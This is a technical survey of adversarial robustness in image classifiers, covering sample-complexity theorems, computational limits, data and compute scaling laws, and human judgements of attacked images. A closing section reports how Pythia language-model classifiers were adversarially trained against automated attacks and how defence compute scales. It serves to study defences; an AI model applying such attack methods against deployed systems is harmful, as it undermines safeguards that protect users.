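The distances measured on real networks raise a similar problem. Starting from random noise, the squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, and starting from natural images gave only slightly smaller values. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, yet the most robust networks fail on more than a quarter of test images under perturbations of length at most 1.74. An attack can succeed at a much shorter distance because it only has to cross the boundary to any other class, not make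 the network 90% confident of a particular one.

### What the correlation can establish

The sampling method itself could produce part of the correlation. A standard network's region is so close to every noise image that the search barely changes the image before it stops. The samples are almost the same as the starting noise, which varies equally in all directions. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the measured 3,060. For such a network, the estimate mainly reflects the noise and provides little information about the region beyond confirming that it is very close to random images.

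A more robust network requires a longer search, which moves the samples further from the noise and gives the network more influence on them. Distance and dimension are therefore not measured independently, so we would expect some correlation between them even if dimension played no causal role.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also a problem because standard networks often assign more than 95% probability to the right class of a test image, while robust ones typically assign only 60–70%. A robust network's region therefore leaves out most of the natural images that it classifies correctly, unlike a standard network's. For CLIP, the threshold was a similarity score of 0.6, but real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description.

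Some of the evidence does not depend on these choices. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and the search turned noise into images that looked like recognisable animals. This never happened with standard networks. But low dimension and robustness are not always closely linked. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as the standard network's.

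Even a perfect correlation would not establish the direction of cause. Adversarial training might make a network robust by shrinking its confident regions, or it might push boundaries away from the training images and shrink the regions as a side effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to reduce the dimension directly and see whether robust accuracy rises. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

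A classifier can be robust even when the region it assigns to each class is large. Suppose the first colour value of an image is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and all the other values are random. A classifier that splits the classes at 0.5 on this value assigns half of the cube to each, so both regions extend in all 3,072 directions. It withstands L∞ perturbations up to 0.5, about 16 times the usual radius. Robust accuracy depends on the boundary's distance from real inputs, so a network could confidently label every noise image "cat" without making any errors near photographs.

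A learner built to use only the first colour value can find this boundary from two examples, one from each class. So an exponentially large region does not imply that a learner needs exponentially many examples to keep the boundary away from the data. Salvatore and colleagues compare trained networks without varying the amount of training data, so their experiments cannot show how much data a robust network needs.

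## The general bound: examples needed grow with the complexity of the robust classifiers

Two examples are enough to learn a robust classifier for the concentric spheres. The number needed grows as √d for the Gaussian clusters and exponentially in d for the hypercube. Much of this difference depends on how rich a family of classifiers the learner must search to find a robust one. If a family has VC dimension V and contains a perfectly robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to V is enough, for any data distribution and any kind of attack. Researchers proved this only in August 2026. The best earlier bound, from 2019, could be exponential in V.

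These results are part of PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory. The learner is given the family of classifiers and the perturbations the attacker may apply to each input, but no information about the data distribution. It must use n random examples to produce, with high probability, a classifier with a robust error of at most α.

### A simple family that defeats robust training

In ordinary learning, it is enough to pick the classifier in the family that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Robust empirical risk minimisation also picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes, but it counts an example as a mistake if any allowed perturbation of it is misclassified. Both rules are proper, meaning they always output a member of the family. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members.

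Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that robust risk minimisation, and every other proper learner, can fail even when V is 1. Their construction can use, for example, 300 inputs, all of the positive class and too far apart for their perturbations to overlap. Each classifier in the family outputs "positive" everywhere except at 100 points, called holes, where it outputs "negative". Each hole is within the attacker's reach of a different one of the 300 inputs. The family has one classifier for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers share a hole.

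This family has a VC dimension of 1. If two points are holes of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are holes of different classifiers, no classifier labels both negative. Either way, the family cannot label the two points in all four ways.

Now suppose that only 200 of the inputs occur in the data, all equally often. The classifier whose holes are next to the other 100 is perfectly robust. A learner with 100 training examples can choose a classifier with no holes next to the inputs it has seen, but the 100 holes must then be next to unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs occur in the data, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, at least 50 holes are therefore next to inputs that occur in the data, which gives a robust error of at least 25%.

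With more examples, the learner could find the right classifier. But for every m, a learner with m examples fails on a version with 3m inputs. Montasser and colleagues combined all these versions into one family that still has a VC dimension of 1, and no number of examples is enough for a proper learner on that family.

An improper learner can easily solve the 300-input problem by outputting "positive" everywhere. That classifier is perfectly robust, although it is not in the family. A majority vote among three different members produces it, because at any point at most one of them has a hole.

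### From exponential to linear

Montasser and colleagues also showed that an improper learner can robustly learn every family with a finite VC dimension. Their method uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another, concentrates each on the perturbed inputs that the earlier ones got wrong, and takes a majority vote. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs a number of examples proportional to

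V × V* / α

Here V* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the family for which every possible pattern of answers occurs at some input. V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, so the bound can be exponential in V.

For many common families, V* is much smaller. For linear classifiers it is about the same as V, so the 2019 bound was only about V², or 9.4 million examples for CIFAR-10 before dividing by α. Even in 2019, exponential dependence on V was only a possibility for unusual families, and nobody had shown that any family needed that many examples.

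No family does. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the factor V*. A few weeks later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published an independent proof of the same bound. If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, it is enough to have

n = C × (V + ln(1/β)) / α

examples, where β is the allowed probability of failure and C is a constant. Ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker cannot change anything, and its worst case already requires this many examples, up to the constant. The bound therefore cannot be improved in general, and in the worst case over distributions an attacker adds at most a constant factor.

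The formula does not include the input dimension, the norm or the perturbation radius. Earlier bounds for an attacker with k possible perturbations per input grew with k, but the new one does not.

If no classifier in the family is perfectly robust, the learner can only try to come close to the best one. This is called agnostic learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that coming within α of the best robust error takes a number of examples proportional to V/α², again as in ordinary learning.

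### Training the vote

The new algorithms are much simpler than the 2019 one. Hanneke and Shaeiri's basic version has three steps:

1. Toss a coin for each training example and keep the example if it comes up heads.
2. Run robust risk minimisation on the examples that are left.
3. Repeat this for many random subsets, and let the resulting classifiers vote on each new input.

Training classifiers on random subsets and letting them vote is an old technique called bagging. Montasser's version differs mainly in drawing the subsets with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once. The proofs start with a vote over all possible subsets, but a random selection is enough if the number of subsets is proportional to V*, plus a term that depends on the allowed probability of failure. The classifiers don't depend on each other, so they can be trained in parallel, unlike those in boosting.

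Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof counts failures on examples left out of training. Remove one of the n examples, train the vote on the rest, and check whether an attacker can make the vote wrong on the removed example. Do this for every example in turn, and let q be the number of failures. The proof shows that q is at most 60V, however large n is:

1. For each failure, choose one perturbed input on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong there. Since half of all subsets leave out the example, at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at this point.
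2. An average classifier is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q chosen points. It follows that at least one-sixteenth of all subsets produce classifiers that are wrong at a fifth or more of them.
3. A family of VC dimension V can produce only a limited number M of different patterns of right and wrong answers at q points. When q is large, M grows only like q^V, far more slowly than 2^q. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least 1/(16M) of all subsets.
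4. A classifier trained on a subset that includes an example is right on all its perturbations, because the family contains a perfectly robust classifier and the minimiser therefore makes no robust errors on its own training examples. A subset can produce the pattern from step 3 only if it leaves out all the examples on which the pattern has errors. If there are at least q/5 of them, at most a share 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do so.
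5. Steps 3 and 4 together give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M. The left side is exponential in q and the right side is not, so q cannot be large.

For example, if V = 1, M is at most q + 1. The inequality holds for q = 48, since 2^9.6 is about 776 and 16 × 49 is 784, but it fails for every larger q. With 10,000 examples, at most 48 can fail. A removed example is just like a new one, so the expected robust error of the vote is below 0.5%.

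Montasser's proof shows more directly why voting helps. For a large share of new inputs, each minimiser may misclassify some perturbation of the input, as in the family with holes. But minimisers trained on different samples mostly misclassify different perturbations, so for a typical input no single perturbation works against many of them. To change the vote, an attacker must find one perturbation that about half of them misclassify.

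This worst perturbation depends on how the minimisers behave overall, not on any particular training sample, so the proof can fix it in advance for every input. Learning to classify the perturbed inputs is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most V.

### Why this does not contradict the exponential cases

The bound is linear in V, but V can be exponential in the input dimension, d. In the hypercube problem, any labelling of the corners may be the true one. A family that contains a robust classifier for each labelling can therefore label all 2^(d−1) corners in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 2^(d−1).

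For each constructed problem, the table gives V for families that contain a robust classifier. For the Gaussian clusters, this classifier is only almost perfectly robust, because the clusters overlap slightly.

| Problem | Family | V | V when d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | all labellings of the corners | 2^(d−1) | a number with 925 digits |
| Concentric spheres | spheres around the centre | 1 | 1 |
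| Concentric spheres | ellipsoids around the centre | at most d(d + 1)/2 | 4.7 million |
| Gaussian clusters | linear classifiers | d + 1 | 3,073 |

On the hypercube, an ordinary learner needs no examples because it can use the faint last coordinate. The 2026 theorems compare ordinary and robust learning on the *same* family and for the worst distribution, where no such shortcut exists. On a distribution that has a shortcut, the gap in examples needed can still be exponential in d.

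Prach and Lampert proved an upper limit for nearest-neighbour classifiers of 37 examples for each of ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes. A family that can give each box its own class has a VC dimension V equal to the number of boxes, so their limit is 37 × V, which is also linear in V and exponential in d.

On the concentric spheres, the number of examples was exponential because training aimed only for ordinary accuracy, so errors had to become very rare before most inputs were far from them. Suppose that d is 3,072 and 99% of inputs should be almost 0.15 or more from every error. The error rate on the inner sphere must then be about 10⁻²⁵ or lower, which would take about 10²⁵ examples if the rate fell only as 1/n. But a vote among ellipsoids that are each robust on their own training examples achieves this with about 28 billion examples, even with the constant of 60 from the proof. Each example is much more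 informative in this case when training requires robustness, because it rules out every ellipsoid that comes too close to it.

In the Gaussian model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robustness takes a number that grows as √d. Both numbers are for one particular kind of distribution, and they are consistent with the general bound for linear classifiers, which is larger and grows as d. Montasser and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed for a particular distribution is harder to characterise, even in ordinary learning. For the separated data studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the worst robust error after n examples is at least a constant times d/n, so the general bound grows at the right rate for linear classifiers.

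The general bound also uses the corrupted-input definition, under which the correct answer at a perturbed input is the class of the original input. It therefore does not apply under the error-region definition, which Gourdeau and colleagues used to prove lower bounds for monotone conjunctions. Those lower bounds are exponential in the number of bits the attacker may flip, even though monotone conjunctions have a VC dimension of only d.

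A large V does not always mean that robust learning is hard, either. Montasser and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust against this attacker. If such a classifier is perfectly robust, one training example is enough to identify it, even if the family contains every possible classifier and V is infinite.

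### What this means for 50,000 images

The bound provides almost no information about neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the constant of 60 and 50,000 examples, the guaranteed error is below 100% only if V is below about 833. Even linear classifiers on 3,072 pixel values have a larger V.

Networks have a far larger V. Ordinary image networks can memorise randomly assigned labels for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so their V is at least 50,000. A robust error of 10% would then require 30 million examples, or 500,000 if the constant were 1 instead of 60. These are minimums, since V could be much larger. The theorems also cover only two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten.

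But this is not evidence that 50,000 images are too few. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning is equally uninformative, yet ordinary networks label more than 99% of test images correctly, so photographs are evidently much easier to learn than the worst distribution. The theorems don't settle whether photographs are also easier to learn robustly, because ordinary and robust learning can be equally hard in the worst case and still differ in difficulty on a particular dataset.

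The theorems rule out a general argument that robustness multiplies the data requirement by an exponential factor for every rich family of classifiers. Anyone who claims that learning to classify photographs robustly takes exponentially many examples must show either that every family containing a robust image classifier has an enormous V, or that something about the distribution of photographs makes this hard.

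### Enough examples, but too much computation

A learner can have enough examples to identify a robust classifier and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet discovered the right algorithm. They argued that the obstacle is computation rather than data.

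Their argument about data relies on counting the candidate classifiers. Suppose that the true distribution is one of N possibilities, each with its own robust classifier. The chance that a classifier with high robust error fails on none of the n training examples shrinks exponentially with n, so a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to rule out all the bad candidates. If each of the d coordinates of the Gaussian centre is +1 or −1, there are 2^d possible centres, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

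Bubeck and colleagues extend this to images that come from a neural network generator, where the number of examples grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. For a generator with 10 million weights and 20 layers, that is 200 million examples, before constants and logarithmic factors. This is far more than 50,000, though the growth is not exponential in d.

The hypercube, by contrast, has 2^(2^(d−1)) possible labellings. The logarithm of this number is proportional to 2^(d−1), so the data requirement is again exponential in d. The argument that a lack of data does not explain adversarial vulnerability therefore assumes that the true distribution belongs to a limited set.

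For computation, their evidence was the problem with hidden directions. This result has two limitations: it covers only statistical-query algorithms, and the robust classifier withstands only perturbations that are small compared with the inputs. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) removes both. It constructs a problem with a classifier that withstands perturbations of the same order as the length of the inputs. Yet no polynomial-time algorithm can find a classifier with even slight robustness, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. (The problem is to recognise square numbers in arithmetic modulo the product of two unknown primes.)

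Even a known robust classifier can be hard to use efficiently. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs problems that have robust classifiers, but none that run in polynomial time. Like the hypercube, all these problems are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues call a similar result for natural data the most important open question for their thesis.

### How many minimisers the vote needs

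Even if robust risk minimisation takes only one step, a learner may have to run it many times. Montasser proves that for some families, a learner needs at least V* runs, however many training examples it has. For these families V* is 2^(V+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when V is 10 and about 2.1 million when V is 20. With fewer runs, the robust error exceeds 20% with a probability of at least one-third. In ordinary learning, three runs are always enough for the best possible growth rate.

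The simplest case has V = 1 and V* = 3. Suppose that the learner has obtained two classifiers from the minimiser, and that an attacker can move a new positive input to point A or a new negative input to point B. The answers are as follows:

| Point | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | A third classifier | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| B | negative | positive | negative | negative |

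The first two classifiers give the same pair of answers at both points, so a learner that has only these two must guess which point is positive, however it combines them. With the third classifier, a majority vote classifies both points correctly. In Montasser's general construction, a learner with fewer than V* classifiers always faces such a pair of points.

The number of training runs can therefore be exponential, even though the 2026 proofs showed that the number of examples need not be. For linear classifiers, however, V* is about V, so the number of runs needed for the vote is roughly proportional to d.

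### Robust learning on Gaussian data

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give a case in which robustness adds little computation. They assume Gaussian inputs and compare their learner with all classifiers whose boundaries have few inputs nearby. This means that the probability of a random input lying within L2 distance r of the boundary is at most K × r, for every r. K is a constant for a single flat boundary or the surface of a ball.

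An older method, polynomial regression, can match the accuracy of the best such classifier. It fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies new inputs by the polynomial's sign. But the resulting boundaries may be close to most of the data, even if those of the classifiers it is compared with are not. So an improper learner, which was necessary for robustness in the family with holes, can also return a classifier that isn't robust.

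One remedy is to penalise polynomials whose value can change a lot within a distance r of an input, as some forms of adversarial training do, but computing the largest change exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial an extra input, a, that represents a distance. They require the polynomial's slope in the original coordinates to be no steeper than its slope in a. Moving the input by r can then raise the value no more than increasing a by r does, so the values at a = r and a = −r limit what an attacker can achieve. The algorithm enforces the slope condition only on average, and smooths the polynomial to make the limits reliable.

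When K × r is at most about the permitted excess error α, the running time is d^(K²/α²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This almost matches the statistical-query lower bound for learning these classifiers without robustness. Robustness adds almost nothing to the running time, or to the number of examples, when ordinary and robust learners are judged against the same family of classifiers.

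The algorithm is far from practical, though. With K = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, and 3,072^100 is about 10^349. The guarantee is also useful only for radii well below 1/K, which is 1.8% of a typical input's length when K = 1 and d = 3,072.

### What adversarial training leaves out

The 2026 bounds assume that robust risk minimisation succeeds. Adversarial training only approximates it, because the attack may miss the most harmful perturbation, and even with a perfect attack, gradient descent may not find the best weights. Step 4 of the counting proof requires every classifier in the vote to correctly classify all perturbations of its own training examples, which adversarial training cannot guarantee.

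The 1-Lipschitz networks that Prach and Lampert fitted to the CIFAR-10 training images come closer to meeting the assumption, but each had much lower certified accuracy on test images than on training images. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a low robust error only for the vote. If the networks have a large V, 50,000 images are too few to guarantee it even for the vote.

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks could reduce robust overfitting in practice. Each network would train on only about half of the images, so it would probably be less robust on its own. Voting would have to make up for this, and the theorems do not show whether it would.

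## How robust accuracy grows with data on real datasets

The theorems don't establish how many photographs a learner needs, but researchers can measure how robust accuracy changes as a training set grows. Schmidt and colleagues found that it was still rising at the largest training sets they tried. Later experiments measured how fast it rises and how much of the gain comes from computation instead of data, and tested whether artificial images can replace real ones.

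### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. When they shrank a training set by some factor, they increased the number of passes through it by the same factor, so that every network received the same amount of computation.

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. After long training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one, both 1-Lipschitz, were about equally robust. This is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, and this built-in knowledge about images helps greatly in ordinary classification. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that such knowledge might also let a learner avoid their lower bound.

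The straight line is only the middle of an S-shaped curve. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust and as accurate as chance, so with ten classes, certified accuracy starts at 10%. On CIFAR-100, the curve is almost flat for the smallest training sets. On MNIST, it flattens as it approaches 100%.

With all 50,000 training images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 62%. If accuracy kept rising by five points per doubling of the data, 20 more points would take four doublings, or 16 times the data. The last column of the table is based instead on a logistic (S-shaped) curve that runs from 10% to 100% and rises by five points per doubling at its steepest.

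| Certified accuracy | Data needed, straight line | Data needed, S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 4 times | 4.5 times |
| 82% | 16 times | 28 times |
| 90% | about 50 times | about 250 times |
| 95% | about 100 times | about 2,600 times |

The two columns agree at first, but at 95% they differ by a factor of more than 25. On the S-curve, reaching 95% would take about 130 million images, and nobody has collected that many real photographs in the style of CIFAR-10.

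On the straight line, each extra point of accuracy requires about 15% more data than the point before, so the data required grows exponentially only with the accuracy gained.

### Why the curve might be logarithmic

Prach and Lampert suggest two possible reasons for the curve's shape, though they do not claim to know the cause. The first assumes that a network's answer for a test image depends on only a few training images, such as the most similar ones. The nth training image has a 1/n chance of being more similar to the test image than all the earlier ones. These chances add up to about 0.69 from n = 50,000 to 100,000, and also from n = 500 to 1,000. Each doubling therefore replaces the most similar image equally often on average. If each replacement helps by the same amount, accuracy rises by the same amount per doubling.

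The second reason concerns the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. For data that vary in k directions, this distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training images. Prach and Lampert measured it on CIFAR-10 and estimated k at about 28, not far from the earlier estimate of 20 for a single class. With k = 28, doubling the data brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance takes about 270 million (2^28) times as much data. When ln n is much smaller than k, the distance falls almost linearly with ln n, but this approximation is rough at 50,000 images, where ln n is already 10.8.

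In this second argument, the amount of data needed is again exponential in the intrinsic dimension. Prach and Lampert calculate that it would take at least 10^31 images for the nearest neighbour to be at an L2 distance of about 1, which makes a robust nearest-neighbour classifier impractical. But that number applies only to learners that do nothing but compare distances. The networks in the same experiments certify 62% of test images with 50,000 examples, so they must be using regularities that nearest neighbours miss.

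### More computation, or more images from a generator

Training longer on the same images helps much less. When Prach and Lampert increased only the number of passes over a fixed dataset, accuracy and certified accuracy both rose at first and then levelled off. They expect extra computation to help more when the dataset also grows.

CIFAR-10 has no more real training images, so Prach and Lampert added up to a million images generated by a diffusion model. The estimated robust accuracy of randomised smoothing kept rising with the number of images. The 1-Lipschitz networks also improved, but their gains eventually shrank because the networks stayed the same size. They suspect that the lower quality of the generated images also contributed.

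A more carefully designed 1-Lipschitz network did better. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) trained one network with different mixtures of real and generated images and measured certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255.

| Images in each training batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |
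| One generated for each real one | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| Three generated for each real one | 78.1% | 50.1% |

Prach and Lampert report that the generated set contained a million images. Adding these to the real images gives 21 times the original data, or 4.4 doublings, so the gain of 8.9 points is about two points per doubling. The S-curve above predicts a gain of about 16 points from the same starting accuracy. Generated images therefore seem to help less than real ones, although these networks also differ from those Prach and Lampert used to measure the slope.

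The benefit of generated images is surprising because the diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 training images. Apart from assumptions built into the model, its images cannot contain information about horses or trucks that was not in the training set. Some outside information did enter through a classifier pretrained on 940 million other photographs, which was used to remove the 20% of generated images that matched their labels worst, but this filtering added only about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. The original images must therefore have contained nearly enough information for a certified accuracy of 78%, even though training on them directly gave 69%. At least part of the apparent shortage of data comes from how networks use the data they have.

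Hu and colleagues instead attribute the gain to generated images being easier to classify on average. In their view, a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity and uses much of it to memorise unusual pictures close to the boundary. When most pictures are easy, more capacity is left for a robust boundary. If so, their networks fit the training data too poorly, whereas Prach and Lampert's networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. The two findings come from different networks and training schedules, so they could both be right. But if Hu and colleagues are right, the gain from a million generated images is poor evidence of how much a million new photographs would help.

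Brau and colleagues report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to eight points in some cases. They think it unlikely that adding more will keep raising it indefinitely.

### A formula for adversarial training

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 62.5% at an L∞ radius of 8/255 with 500,000 extra images from the web. Adversarial training has since used far larger sets of generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) showed that the quality of these images matters, and reached 70.69% with a network of 267 million parameters.

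Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight networks of the same type, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. In nearly all cases, a network saw each image only once. They varied image quality by using three generators and different numbers of generation steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero if the two match exactly. Their datasets had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

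The main formula that they fitted to these runs is

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is measured on test images and combines the network's errors with and without an attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. For ideal images with an FID of zero, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. With the best real generator, B falls to about 7.5 but E rises to 0.56.

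A second fit turns the loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

For ideal images, the remaining loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. The best generator available to Bartoldson and colleagues limits accuracy to about 84%, no matter how many images it produces.

Returns diminish quickly under the formula, since doubling the data reduces the second term by only 15%. With the best generator, going from 5 million to 10 million images adds about 2.4 points, while going from 500 million to a billion adds about 0.8. Halving the term takes about 20 times as much data, so the number of images needed grows roughly as the fourth power of one divided by the term. This growth is very steep, but it is polynomial. Over a few doublings, a power law of this kind looks like a straight line against the logarithm of the data, so measurements over a short range can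 support an "exponential" description when a polynomial would fit as well.

Bartoldson and colleagues used their formulas to better balance network size and the amount of training data. The best results come from increasing both at about the same rate, and by this standard Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

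Their largest run set the record of 73.71%. The network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, mixed with one real image for every seven generated ones. For a network and dataset of this size, the formula predicts about 74% accuracy under an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack. Accuracy under that attack is typically about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the prediction was about a point too low.

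Over two years later, in October 2026, Brau and colleagues still describe this as the best result. The network used about 550 times as many different images as Carmon and colleagues' 2019 network and scored 11 points higher. Even if the whole gain came from data, each doubling would have added only about 1.2 points on average.

### How much computation it would take to match people

Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, because the inner attack takes ten steps. The record run took over 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that make up network training. The table applies the fitted formulas to larger compute budgets, using the best split between parameters and images for each.

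| Training computation, FLOPs | Best generator of 2024 | Ideal generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73% | 78% |
| 10^23 | 78% | 83% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 86% |
| 10^27 | 82% | 87% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Better images help about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation at the top of the table, and more further down. Starting from 10^25 FLOPs, no increase in computation would make up for the difference in image quality.

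Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with ideal data. That would take 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024 roughly 3,000 years. According to the formula, the network would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on 45 trillion images. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will have to come from better training algorithms and network designs.

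The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest of the eight networks trained on 100 million images took about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, so 10^30 is about four billion times as much. The estimate is also sensitive to the formula used. A second formula, which allows for overfitting on poor images, fits the same runs about equally well but gives an E of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling for ideal images from 90% to 87%. The results apply to one type of network with one training method, and a better method could have a different curve. They do show that scaling up the 2024 method takes a very large amount of compute to gain a few points.

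### What people see in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what a picture shows. To check whether they did, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can describe images, assigned each attacked picture to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later did the same for the original pictures.

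The people were right about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 was right about 44%. The people's accuracy was about 25% higher on the originals, so the attack misled them too, although it targeted only the network.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants recognised the original class, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network, and many of these images clearly showed an animal or object of that class.

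| | All 10,000 test images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The 90.46% estimate for people assumes that they would have correctly classified every image that the network classified correctly under attack. Nobody tested this, so the estimate is an upper bound on these participants' accuracy. It is close to the 90% ceiling from the scaling formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for both numbers. The match is weaker with the alternative ceiling of 87%.

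Three participants from the same team, all of whom knew the dataset well, are too few to give a precise share, but the main finding does not depend on it. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, an attack on a robust network can turn a small, blurry picture of one animal into a picture of another, and a classifier should not learn to keep the old label, however much training data it has. Even with the invalid images removed, the best network is still about 17 points behind people.

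Such images may also affect training. In at least one example, the weaker attack used during adversarial training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but training still used the label "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training as well, but it is unknown how much this would help.

### Larger photographs and larger networks

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets and improves more slowly. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-100 network keeps 54% accuracy under attack at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet is 64%, but at a radius of only 4/255. The comparison may omit the best networks for these datasets, since its best CIFAR-10 network has 64% robust accuracy, almost ten points below the record.

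ImageNet allows a cleaner test of network size, because it gives a large network many more real images to learn from. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks of increasing width on 400 of its classes. Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the number of parameters grew sixteenfold to one billion. Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points, and the gains did not level off. Adding layers instead of width stopped helping after 64 layers.

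On CIFAR-10, by contrast, robust overfitting held back the larger LipNeXt networks until they were trained with generated images. On CIFAR-100, such images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network from 44.1% to 51.2% at a radius of 36/255, and doubling the network's size then added four points. A larger network seems to help mainly when it has enough data, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that network size and the amount of data should grow together. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned web images to future work.

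Networks trained on very large image collections do resist many other kinds of disturbance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares networks ranging from ResNet50, a small standard design, to DINOv2-G, one of the largest image models. Across this range, the share of changed images that fool a network falls from nearly 50% to below 15%, a drop of about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The training method makes little difference to this trend.

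However, the changes in this comparison are random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, common image faults such as blur, and unusual renderings of familiar things. None is the worst perturbation within a given radius, so the trend cannot show that size or data alone produces an input margin. The networks also differ in both size and training data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Language models

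For language models, the comparable question is whether defending a model takes more or fewer resources as the model grows. Text has no brightness steps, so researchers cannot use a perturbation radius and usually measure attack success instead, which is the share of inputs for which an attacker with a fixed budget gets the wrong output.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports such measurements for Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The computation used for pretraining, the initial training on general text, is therefore proportional to model size. In the experiments, the models became classifiers, such as spam detectors, and trained on adversarial examples until a strong automated attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The computation counted for the defence includes both the training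 and the search for adversarial examples.

The computation needed to defend a model grew as its pretraining computation to the power of about 0.6. Leaving out one model size at a time gave powers from 0.55 to 0.66. A model with ten times the pretraining computation thus takes about four times as much computation to defend, and the defence falls to about 40% of its former share of the total. A fit without the largest model also correctly predicted how much computation defending that model took.

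The result depends on the attack used in training. When the classifiers were trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target, so more computation could not make up for training examples that were too easy.

In earlier work cited in the same paper, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, but each round of training took more computation. For these models, size can partly replace adversarial data. The measurements do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from additional computation, because the attack used the same amount of computation as the models grew. They also cover only classification tasks with a clear right answer, and a 10% success rate still gives an attacker many opportunities.

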